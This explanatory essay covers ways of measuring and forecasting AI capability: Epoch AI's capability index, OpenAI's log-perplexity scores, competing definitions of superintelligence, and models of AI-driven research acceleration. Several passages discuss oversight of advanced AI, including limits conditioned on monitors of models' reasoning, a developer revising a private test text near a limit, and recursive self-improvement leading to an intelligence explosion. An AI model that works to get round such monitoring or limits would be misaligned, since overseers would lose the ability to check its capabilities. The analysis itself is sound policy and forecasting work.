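A benchmark can separate two models only if they don't both score near zero or near full marks. Old and new models therefore tend to take different tests, and the ECI puts them on one scale by estimating how hard each test is. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The slope *α* measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. If *C* equals *D*, the model scores 50%.

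Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, Model A scores 50% and Model B scores 88%, which puts B 2 units above A. B scores 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 2 units harder than the easy one. Model C has taken only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above B and 3 above A. The index can therefore rank A against C although they have no test in common, and it predicts that C would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

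Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together by finding the values that best fit the known results. The data cover about 200 models, most of which have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167.

No ECI score marks the ability of an average adult or the best expert, so a forecaster can't translate "superintelligence" into a number of points. Epoch AI chose the scale's zero and the size of its unit, and GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version. Naam reports a rule of thumb that comes closest to a translation, in which a five-point increase goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would mean a horizon about ten times as long. But the rule comes from models that METR could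 measure, and interpreting ECI scores this way brings in the time horizon's faults.

### Whether ECI points are equal steps

ECI points are equal steps only because Epoch AI assumed a particular S-shaped curve, the logistic, in its formula. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly as much extra capability as going from 50% to 88%. If Epoch AI had used the cumulative bell curve instead, the second gain would take about a quarter less extra capability than the first. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that other curves can fit benchmark results just as well.

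The choice of curve matters little for the broad picture, since a different curve would mostly shift the gaps between neighbouring models. The choice of tests is a bigger concern. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, and since 2024 many new ones have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the newest models' strengths. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. This change in tests could partly explain why the ECI started rising faster in mid-2024. METR's time horizons started rising faster at around the same time, but METR also joined an easier set of tasks to a harder one, so the two scores might share a distortion. The essay calls its evidence for this "far from conclusive".

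The question matters because people use such scores to state rates of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before comes from the company's own benchmark index. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year, from 100 to 110, and by 19 points in the next, to 129. If the points between 110 and 129 are worth about half as much as those between 100 and 110, there was no acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up and warned that the index might exaggerate the improvement.

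The ECI is therefore best read as a very good ordinal scale whose intervals are roughly accurate between nearby scores. It still improves on five levels because it distinguishes about 200 models, doesn't depend on one benchmark, and can be recalculated with a different assumed curve.

### Log-perplexity and OpenAI's figures

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model gives a probability to everything that could come next. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came. For a text of *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token *i*:

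log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Perplexity is *e*^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely options for each token.

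Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The scores measure how well a model predicts after pretraining, before developers train it to follow instructions or reason at length. Pachocki argues that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining and that later training draws them out.

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code that the models hadn't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki calls the measure cross-entropy loss, which researchers normally compute with natural logarithms. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI does too.

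| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | New abilities, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Making good use of written-out reasoning |
| Models below 0.8 | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that solved open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | "Groundbreaking" mathematical results |
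| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | More transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

If OpenAI used base-2 logarithms instead, the perplexities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would be 1.99 and 1.88. The order would be the same.

The differences look small. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. The future models would be at about 50%. Someone who saw only these percentages would hardly guess that they separate the first ChatGPT from a system that solves problems mathematicians had thought about for years.

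### What log-perplexity misses

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his measure. One is that developers use different data and so can't easily compare scores. They also divide text into tokens differently. Two models that predict a 400-byte passage equally well, with a total error of 80, would have log-perplexities of 0.80 and 0.64 if one split the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and OpenAI's model at 0.76.

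Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested reporting the error per byte instead of per token. In the example, both models would then score 0.29 bits per byte. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft also published a score of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its private test text and the two companies divide text in the same way. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that other outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. Anthropic had not published comparable scores by late November. thezvi thinks securities law may prevent it from doing so until mid-December, because it had recently sold shares to the public.

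Pachocki also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Perplexity can even favour a model that makes more mistakes. Suppose each token has only two possible values. One model always gives the correct value a probability of 60%, so its best guess is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. Another gives the correct value 99% in four cases out of five and 20% in the fifth. It guesses wrong a fifth of the time, yet it has a better log-perplexity of 0.33. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, proves a related result for models of a common type. If such a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which its perplexity is very low even though its predictions are wrong. This counts against using perplexity to choose between two similar models, but it matters less when the same company's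 models improve over several years on the same text.

More seriously, the score leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. METR's 50% horizon still rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours between the two models. Log-perplexity alone would not have revealed the arrival of models that reason before they answer, probably the largest change of those years.

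Part of that flat stretch may be an artefact. OpenAI changed how its models divide text after GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI's sample of test text is small. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to AI's own contributions.

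The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so even a perfect predictor would score above zero. If this minimum is 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 15% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.6, the same step removes 44%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, which would mean that equal differences in log-perplexity aren't equal differences in capability.

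### Limits on the score

Pachocki proposes that developers publish the score and also agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of sufficient progress is a successor to the monitors that currently check a model's written-out reasoning for signs of trouble. The first limit would come with a description of what developers must achieve before going further. More limits would follow, which would bring back a scale with numbered stages.

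Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the proposal eight days later. They call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". They want permission to pass the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They argue that shared standards would protect cautious companies from falling behind reckless ones. OpenAI says it published its scores as a step towards such standards.

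Neither text specifies where the first limit should be. Pachocki's also doesn't specify the milestone for passing it, how to measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

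Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise those limits as human abilities grow, but a way to measure the gap is missing. OpenAI's scores include no human result, and it isn't clear that one would be useful, because an engineer who writes excellent code may be poor at assigning a probability to each fragment of someone else's code. Developers could use perplexity to limit how much each model improves on the last, but they would need a different measure to limit its lead over people.

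Choosing a test text would also be contentious. A developer that measures its models on its own private code can revise the sample when a model comes too close to a limit. If everyone uses the same public text, developers can train on it. An independent body could keep a secret text that covers law, medicine and ordinary conversation as well as code, and report errors per byte, but it would need access to every developer's unreleased models.

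### Limits for abilities that nobody predicted

In OpenAI's figures, the score changes smoothly, but some abilities seemed to arrive suddenly. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about the graph. It is debatable whether this strengthens or weakens the case for limits on the score.

Abilities can appear suddenly even when a model improves smoothly and no particular score marks a threshold. Suppose a proof takes 500 steps and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the proof in less than 1% of attempts, while one with 99.9% accuracy per step completes it in 61%. An observer who counts only finished proofs sees a new ability, although accuracy per step rose by just 0.9 percentage points.

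The gaps between models could also make the change look more sudden than it was. Pachocki reports that the mathematical results began once OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76. If the previous model was at, say, 0.80, a model at 0.79 might already have had some of these abilities, and nobody would know. thezvi adds that almost everything about the models improves over time, so better mathematics following a lower score doesn't show that the score caused the improvement.

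The main argument for limits on the score is that developers can't write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking works because people already knew what a dangerous hacker could do. Pachocki admits that nobody may be testing for the abilities he expects between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit on log-perplexity would make developers stop and examine the model anyway, and they can measure the score while the model is still in training. Engineers fill a new reservoir in stages for a similar reason, inspecting the dam at each stage because they don't know at what height a leak would appear.

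The argument against limits based on the score is that a limit is useful only if developers reach it before the danger, and the score doesn't show where the danger begins. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at 0.75, the mathematical and hacking abilities would have appeared before they reached that limit. A first limit at 0.70 might work no better, since an unforeseen ability could appear at 0.73. Stopping more often reduces this risk but costs more, and because the floor is unknown, equal steps may become more dangerous as the score falls.

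Because a model's new abilities are unpredictable, the limits make sense as checkpoints but not as levels of ability. Developers can reasonably stop at 0.70 and spend two months searching a model for new abilities, even if 0.70 is arbitrary. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a model at 0.71 is safe, or to forecast the date of "the 0.70 level" as though people knew what such a model could do.

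Pretraining checkpoints would also need a counterpart in later training. A limit just below GPT-4's score might not have stopped anything between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which OpenAI taught its models to reason and to work for hours as agents. For models whose pretraining score isn't changing, limits would have to depend almost entirely on the other evaluations that Altman and Brockman want to use alongside perplexity, and somebody would still have to decide which results require a developer to stop.

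## What counts as superintelligence

OpenAI's proposal to limit how far superintelligence gets ahead of people depends on how superintelligence is defined. Definitions differ widely in which people the AI is compared with, which tasks count, and how much better the AI has to be.

| Definition | Compared with | Scope | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's "ultraintelligent machine" (1965) | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far better |
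| Bostrom's superintelligence (2014) | The best human minds | Many very general cognitive domains | Greatly better |
| AI Futures Project's SAR (superhuman AI researcher) | The best AI researchers | AI research | Good enough to replace them all |
| AI Futures Project's TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) | The top experts in each field | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good |
| AI Futures Project's ASI | The best people in each field | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Ahead by twice the gap between the best person and the median professional |
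| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better |
| Altman's image (2026) | Everybody added together | Intellectual capacity | More of it inside data centres than outside |

Google DeepMind's Level 5 resembles the Statement's definition but has no margin, so narrowly beating everybody is enough.

### The people, the tasks and the margin

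"All humans" can mean each person separately or everyone working together. An AI might outperform every individual chemist and still lose to a drug company that employs five thousand of them. How much a group adds depends on the task. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet, but the same group would easily have transcribed a national archive faster than he could.

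The Statement on Superintelligence is a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It doesn't specify which meaning of "all humans" applies. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) described the target as AI systems "more intelligent than humans", which also leaves out how far the systems must surpass humans. Some readers would think existing chatbots already meet that description.

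The British mathematician I. J. Good included all intellectual activities in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine because designing machines is one of them. Such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". But his argument only needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, which is close to what *AI 2027* calls a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with an AI that is bad at other intellectual work, such as poetry or contract law.

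None of the definitions in the table includes physical tasks. An AI that outperformed every engineer at designing artificial hips would qualify even if no robot could implant one. Anyone who expects superintelligence to replace surgeons soon after it arrives therefore also expects robots to be able to perform surgery by then.

Qualifiers such as "virtually all" are needed because some tasks leave no room for improvement. Nobody can be far better than a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, since perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw.

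"Far better" and "significantly better" are vague. The AI Futures Project is unusual in specifying the margin, which is twice the gap between the median professional and the best human. If the median chess professional has a rating of 2,500 and the best player has 2,850, the gap is 350 points, so a program needs a rating of 3,550, or 700 points more than the best player. The strongest programs are rated around 3,600 and would narrowly qualify, although their ratings come from games between programs and are only roughly comparable with human ones. If the definition used the median club player instead, with a rating of 1,500, the threshold would be 5,550, far above any program's rating.

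This rule only works if gaps in ability can be measured. Chess ratings meet this condition because a given rating gap always implies the same expected result. Legal advice and historical research have no such scale, so two experts could agree that an AI was better than the best historian and have no way to settle whether its lead was large enough.

### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence that would far surpass people: much faster minds, large collections of lesser minds, and minds of much better quality. A *speed superintelligence* running at 10,000 times human speed would finish a year's worth of human thinking in 53 minutes, but waiting for a one-day laboratory experiment would feel like 27 years.

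A *collective superintelligence* does best at problems that divide into parts, such as designing an airliner. Writing a symphony is harder to divide, so a thousand mediocre composers won't necessarily produce a good one.

Bostrom compares the advantage a *quality superintelligence* would have over people to the advantage people have over other animals. Chimpanzees wouldn't discover calculus even if there were a billion of them, or if they thought a thousand times faster.

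Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. But the three might arrive years apart, so a forecast of "superintelligence" that doesn't specify the form could be right about one and wrong about another.

Altman's image is closest to the collective form, but it is about the quantity of intellectual capacity. If data centres ran 100 million copies of an AI as able as an average office worker and 100 times as fast, together they would do the work of 10 billion people, more than the world's population. Yet no copy could do anything that an average office worker couldn't do with enough time. A system that far surpassed every scientist, on the other hand, might be so expensive that its owner could run only three copies. It would satisfy Good's definition, but nearly all of the world's intellectual capacity would remain outside data centres.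 Altman's milestone could therefore come before or after Good's.

### Beating *n* people who have time *t*

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a framework that puts most of these definitions on one map. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI has to be better than people at recognizing objects in a picture or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because most longer projects break down into shorter parts, according to AISafety.info's *What is the t-AGI framework?*

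The framework can also include the number of experts the AI is compared with. A *(t, n)-AGI* beats *n* experts working together for time *t*. Ngo thinks of superintelligence as something like a (one year, 8 billion)-AGI. The other placements in this table are approximate, and the staff numbers are only examples.

| Milestone | Number of people, *n* | Their time, *t* |
|---|---|---|
| One-second AGI | 1 | 1 second |
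| TED-AI | 1 top expert | Years |
| OpenAI's Level 5, for a web shop | 2 | 1 year |
| OpenAI's Level 5, for a teaching hospital | 5,000 | 1 year |
| Superintelligence, according to Ngo | 8 billion | 1 year |

A SAR is at the same level as TED-AI, but only for AI research tasks. Good's and Bostrom's definitions require AI to outperform humans by a margin. Ngo's framework doesn't include a margin, but giving the human side more people and time can serve as one. For example, "far better than the best physicist" could mean that the AI would still win if the physicist had a hundred colleagues and ten years to work. On that reading, both definitions fall between TED-AI and Ngo's superintelligence.

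More people with more time can normally do at least as well as fewer people with less time, so some points on the map are clearly above others. Other pairs of points can't be ranked. For example, one person with a year and 365 people with a day have the same total working time, but the one person will write a better novel and the 365 will find more errors in a hospital's patient records.

One weakness of the framework is that its time limit doesn't count what the experts learned beforehand. A chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move is drawing on perhaps twenty years of practice, so a "one-second" task can be very hard for an AI to win. It is also easy to confuse whose time *t* measures. AISafety.info describes Ngo's superintelligence as taking a year to outperform humanity, but in Ngo's definition the year is the time given to the people, and the AI might finish in an afternoon.

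AISafety.info uses METR's time horizon, a related measure, to estimate how quickly *t* is growing. But a five-hour time horizon requires only a 50% success rate, mostly on software tasks, while a five-hour AGI would have to outperform most experts given five hours, in most fields. Existing agents are probably further from that standard than their time horizons suggest.

### Why ordinary tests stop working

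Ngo's definition of superintelligence is impossible to test directly, because a test would require 8 billion people to spend a year on an exam. Comparisons with humans also fail well below that level, because percentiles can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone in the sample.

Benchmarks have a similar ceiling because the people who write the questions usually have to know the answers. Errors in the answer key also matter more as systems improve. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the key is wrong on 25 of them. A system that is right 99% of the time scores about 94%, while one that is right 99.9% of the time, making a tenth as many mistakes, scores about 95%.

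Without an answer key, somebody has to judge the answers, and judges can mistake a good answer for an error. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. A panel scoring each move as it was played would have marked this one down, although AlphaGo won the game and the move became famous.

In Go, the result of the game can show that the panel was wrong, but a legal or military strategy may never get such a test. Judges might prefer a weaker argument because they can follow it, or accept a wrong one because it is fluent. Adding judges won't help if they all make the same mistake. A second AI could explain the argument to them, but then the verdict depends on whether the second AI is right.

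Eliot's scale for legal AI puts "superhuman" at Level 6, above full autonomy, and he calls that level a placeholder. Leaving the details until someone has a plausible candidate for the level seems better than inventing a test nobody could apply.

### Tests that still work

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from the product could take centuries with ordinary methods. A tester can therefore set such a problem and check the answer without being able to solve it.

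Proofs in Lean have the same advantage. No human fully understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge developed with Claude, but independent checkers could confirm it. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so on this one task the result beat a fairly large *n* and a very large *t*. But Claude had Alpöge's help and could build on what those mathematicians had published. One proof also doesn't show that a system is better than people at most tasks. Failure on an open problem is weak evidence of a limit, because the problem may have no solution.

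Contests can measure systems that are far above people because the systems can play one another. In the rating system used for chess, a player who is *d* points ahead of an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Suppose program X scores 91% against the best human player, and program Y scores 91% against X. Each lead is about 400 points, so Y is about 800 points above the human. The formula predicts that Y would score 99% against the human, even if the two never play. Testers could run similar contests in negotiation, trading, or attacking and defending computer networks.

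A chain of contests can mislead if the last program has a weakness that the others don't exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program generally thought to be stronger than any professional. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. A rating is therefore better evidence of superhuman play if somebody has also tried hard to find ways to beat the program and failed.

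Real-world outcomes are the most convincing test, but also the slowest. Whether a new drug cures patients doesn't depend on what judges think of the theory behind it. But many outcomes depend heavily on luck. An investor who correctly predicts whether the market will rise or fall on 55% of days needs about 400 days before her record can be distinguished from guessing by the usual statistical standard. A chief executive who decides on one merger every five years will never have a long enough record to separate skill from luck. There are also outcomes nobody should want to test, such as whether an AI can talk a population into a war.

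A SAR is probably the easiest milestone in the first table to test by outcomes. An AI company could take its human researchers off a project for six months and see whether its models kept improving as fast. Measuring the pace of improvement is hard, as the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration shows, but it is much easier than finding out whether an AI surpasses the best person in every field.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

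On September 29, 2026, the US government adopted the term "super intelligence" for something much broader than any of these definitions. President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". He explained that "the word super is the best word of all", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

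The order's full text, as published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term as covering exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* includes any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing a real or virtual environment, for objectives that people set. It doesn't compare the system with people or set a margin by which it must outperform them. A spam filter that predicts which messages are junk appears to qualify, so superintelligence under this definition has existed for decades.

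On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary commitment to internal controls, a team that checks them, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Neither IANS's long quotations from the accord nor the summary in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) defines super intelligence. The accord addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", so the term "super intelligence" in its title does little to determine who should follow it.

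The government has kept using the phrase. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced it was updating its communications, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. By early December officials had met the AI companies to discuss how to carry out the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, and want the oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

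Companies and private citizens can still say "artificial intelligence" because the order binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains. That could change for publicly traded companies. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reported Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and could face a free speech challenge. If it survived, a company that sells invoice-sorting software might have to describe its business to investors as "super intelligence".

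A narrower official definition is possible. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition to Congress that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. It doesn't require the proposal to be public, and news coverage up to 4 December appears not to mention one. Arnold & Porter point out that a new definition could change which products fall under existing laws. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in those laws with a term for only the most advanced systems, a simple program for screening job applicants might no longer fall under them.

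Congress may prefer a different approach, since Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and may not want to adopt Trump's term. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Those requirements would be much closer to the SAR milestone than to the executive order's definition, and would cover an activity that an auditor could look for inside a company.

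Forecasters can no longer treat official statements about "super intelligence" as evidence of superintelligence in any of the older senses. A bet that pays out if the US government announces that an American company has built "super intelligence" could pay out even if the announced system were only a spam filter.

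## Dating superintelligence from trends and models of AI research

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years usually argue in two steps. First they extrapolate some measure of AI's abilities to estimate when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all of a company's programming. Then they estimate how much faster AI research will go once AI does most of it, and therefore how long the remaining progress to superintelligence will take. The second step relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI with less and less help from people.

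Definitions of AI self-improvement differ on how much human involvement they allow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an AI that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, doubts that self-improvement has a single starting moment. He thinks it has clearly begun once progress drives further progress and seems likely to achieve in less time what used to take many years. A company whose managers still approve every training run could meet his description but not the newspaper's.

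### Extrapolating to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, treats the automated coder as the first major milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers might still be useful at that point, because the definition only compares losing them with losing the AI.

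The group's original method for dating this milestone used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The longest 50% time horizon METR has published is "at least 16 hours". A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings.

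| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for the trend since 2024 | 1.7 years | January 2028 |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo's estimate in April 2026 | 2.3 years | September 2028 |
| 7 months | METR's older long-run trend | 4.1 years | June 2030 |

Forecasters set the required horizon by judgment. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this brings the forecast date forward by about six months without any change in the assumed rate of AI progress. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the same update, so by this formula the shorter horizon accounts for roughly a third of that change.

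His requirement is for the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes nine doublings, or three years if each takes four months. That would be mid-2029, a year later than his median, so he must also expect the doublings to get faster.

Dates extrapolated from METR's time horizons depend on whether a "week" means calendar time or working time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and assumes it doubles every seven months. On that trend, AI could complete tasks lasting a week by 2028, a month by 2029 and a year by 2031. These dates fit a week of 168 hours, including nights and weekends. But METR measures working time, and with 40-hour weeks the same formula gives 2027, 2028 and 2030.

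The doubling time may not last either. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason for both changes is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A developer that uses 1% of its computing power for this stage can increase that share fiftyfold without buying many more chips. Once the share reaches half, further growth depends on the developer's total computing power.

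Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A new training method can raise the rate of progress once without raising it again the following year, so it's still unclear from this finding which doubling time to use.

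In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) express doubts about their own method because, they say, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift, their preferred measure, is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

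An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Suppose engineers go from 1.5 to 2 times their unaided speed in six months. The extra speed has doubled, from 0.5 to 1, and five more doublings at that rate would bring the engineers to 33 times their unaided speed in another two and a half years. If the forecaster instead extrapolated the whole uplift, which grew by a third in those six months, reaching 33 times would take almost five years.

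Uplift is also hard to measure. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall METR's finding that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower in the first half of 2025. METR then began a larger experiment with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who did take part probably gained least from AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long they had spent on each task.

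### How automated research could speed up the rest

The AI Futures Project's computer model for the second step tracks *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. AI can raise this efficiency by writing the code for experiments, and later by choosing which experiments are worth running, a skill the group calls research taste.

The outcome depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. The table shows a simplified model of this. In each row, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and every doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast.

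| Research needed for each new doubling | Effect of doubling the researchers' speed | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times as much as for the last | Twice the output | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 … |
| 2.5 times as much | Twice the output | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7 … |
| 1.6 times as much | 1.41 times the output, because of limited computing power | 6, 6.8, 7.7, 8.7 … |

In the first row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and mathematically an unlimited number of them fit within 30 months. Real software would reach some physical limit first, but it might improve enormously before then. In the second row, diminishing returns slow progress.

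The third row has the same diminishing returns as the first, but the researchers share a fixed amount of computing power. If they think up experiments twice as fast, they still can't run twice as many. This limit alone changes the result from an explosion to a slowdown. In reality, companies buy more chips every year, so computing power is less limited than this row assumes, but they can't buy chips as fast as AI might come up with ideas.

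The same reasoning gives an estimate of the time between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which can replace a company's human researchers, and superintelligence. If human researchers would need 15 years to get from one to the other, automated research at 20 times their speed would need nine months. If limited computing power held it to five times their speed, it would need three years. Forecasters have very little evidence about the speedup, since nobody has run a SAR, or about how much research separates a SAR from superintelligence.

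Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away. The model assumes a "software-only singularity", in which better software is enough to keep progress accelerating. This amounts to assuming the first row of the table, so the model is useful for timing an explosion but not for judging whether one will happen.

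### The forecasts from AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AGI | 2027 as the most likely year, with somewhat later medians |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median in late 2029 |
| April 2026 update | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median in mid-2028 |
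| August 2026 update | SAR | Kokotajlo's median around the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 update | SAR | Likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters |

The table can't show the exact size of every change because the milestones differ. An automated coder should normally come before a SAR, which also needs research taste. Kokotajlo also expected faster progress than the rest of the group, whose dates were later than his until November.

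AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) dated the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding. In November 2026, mainly because of one study, the group concluded that this speed-up had been much larger than the 2025 model predicted.

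### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that there were four of them.

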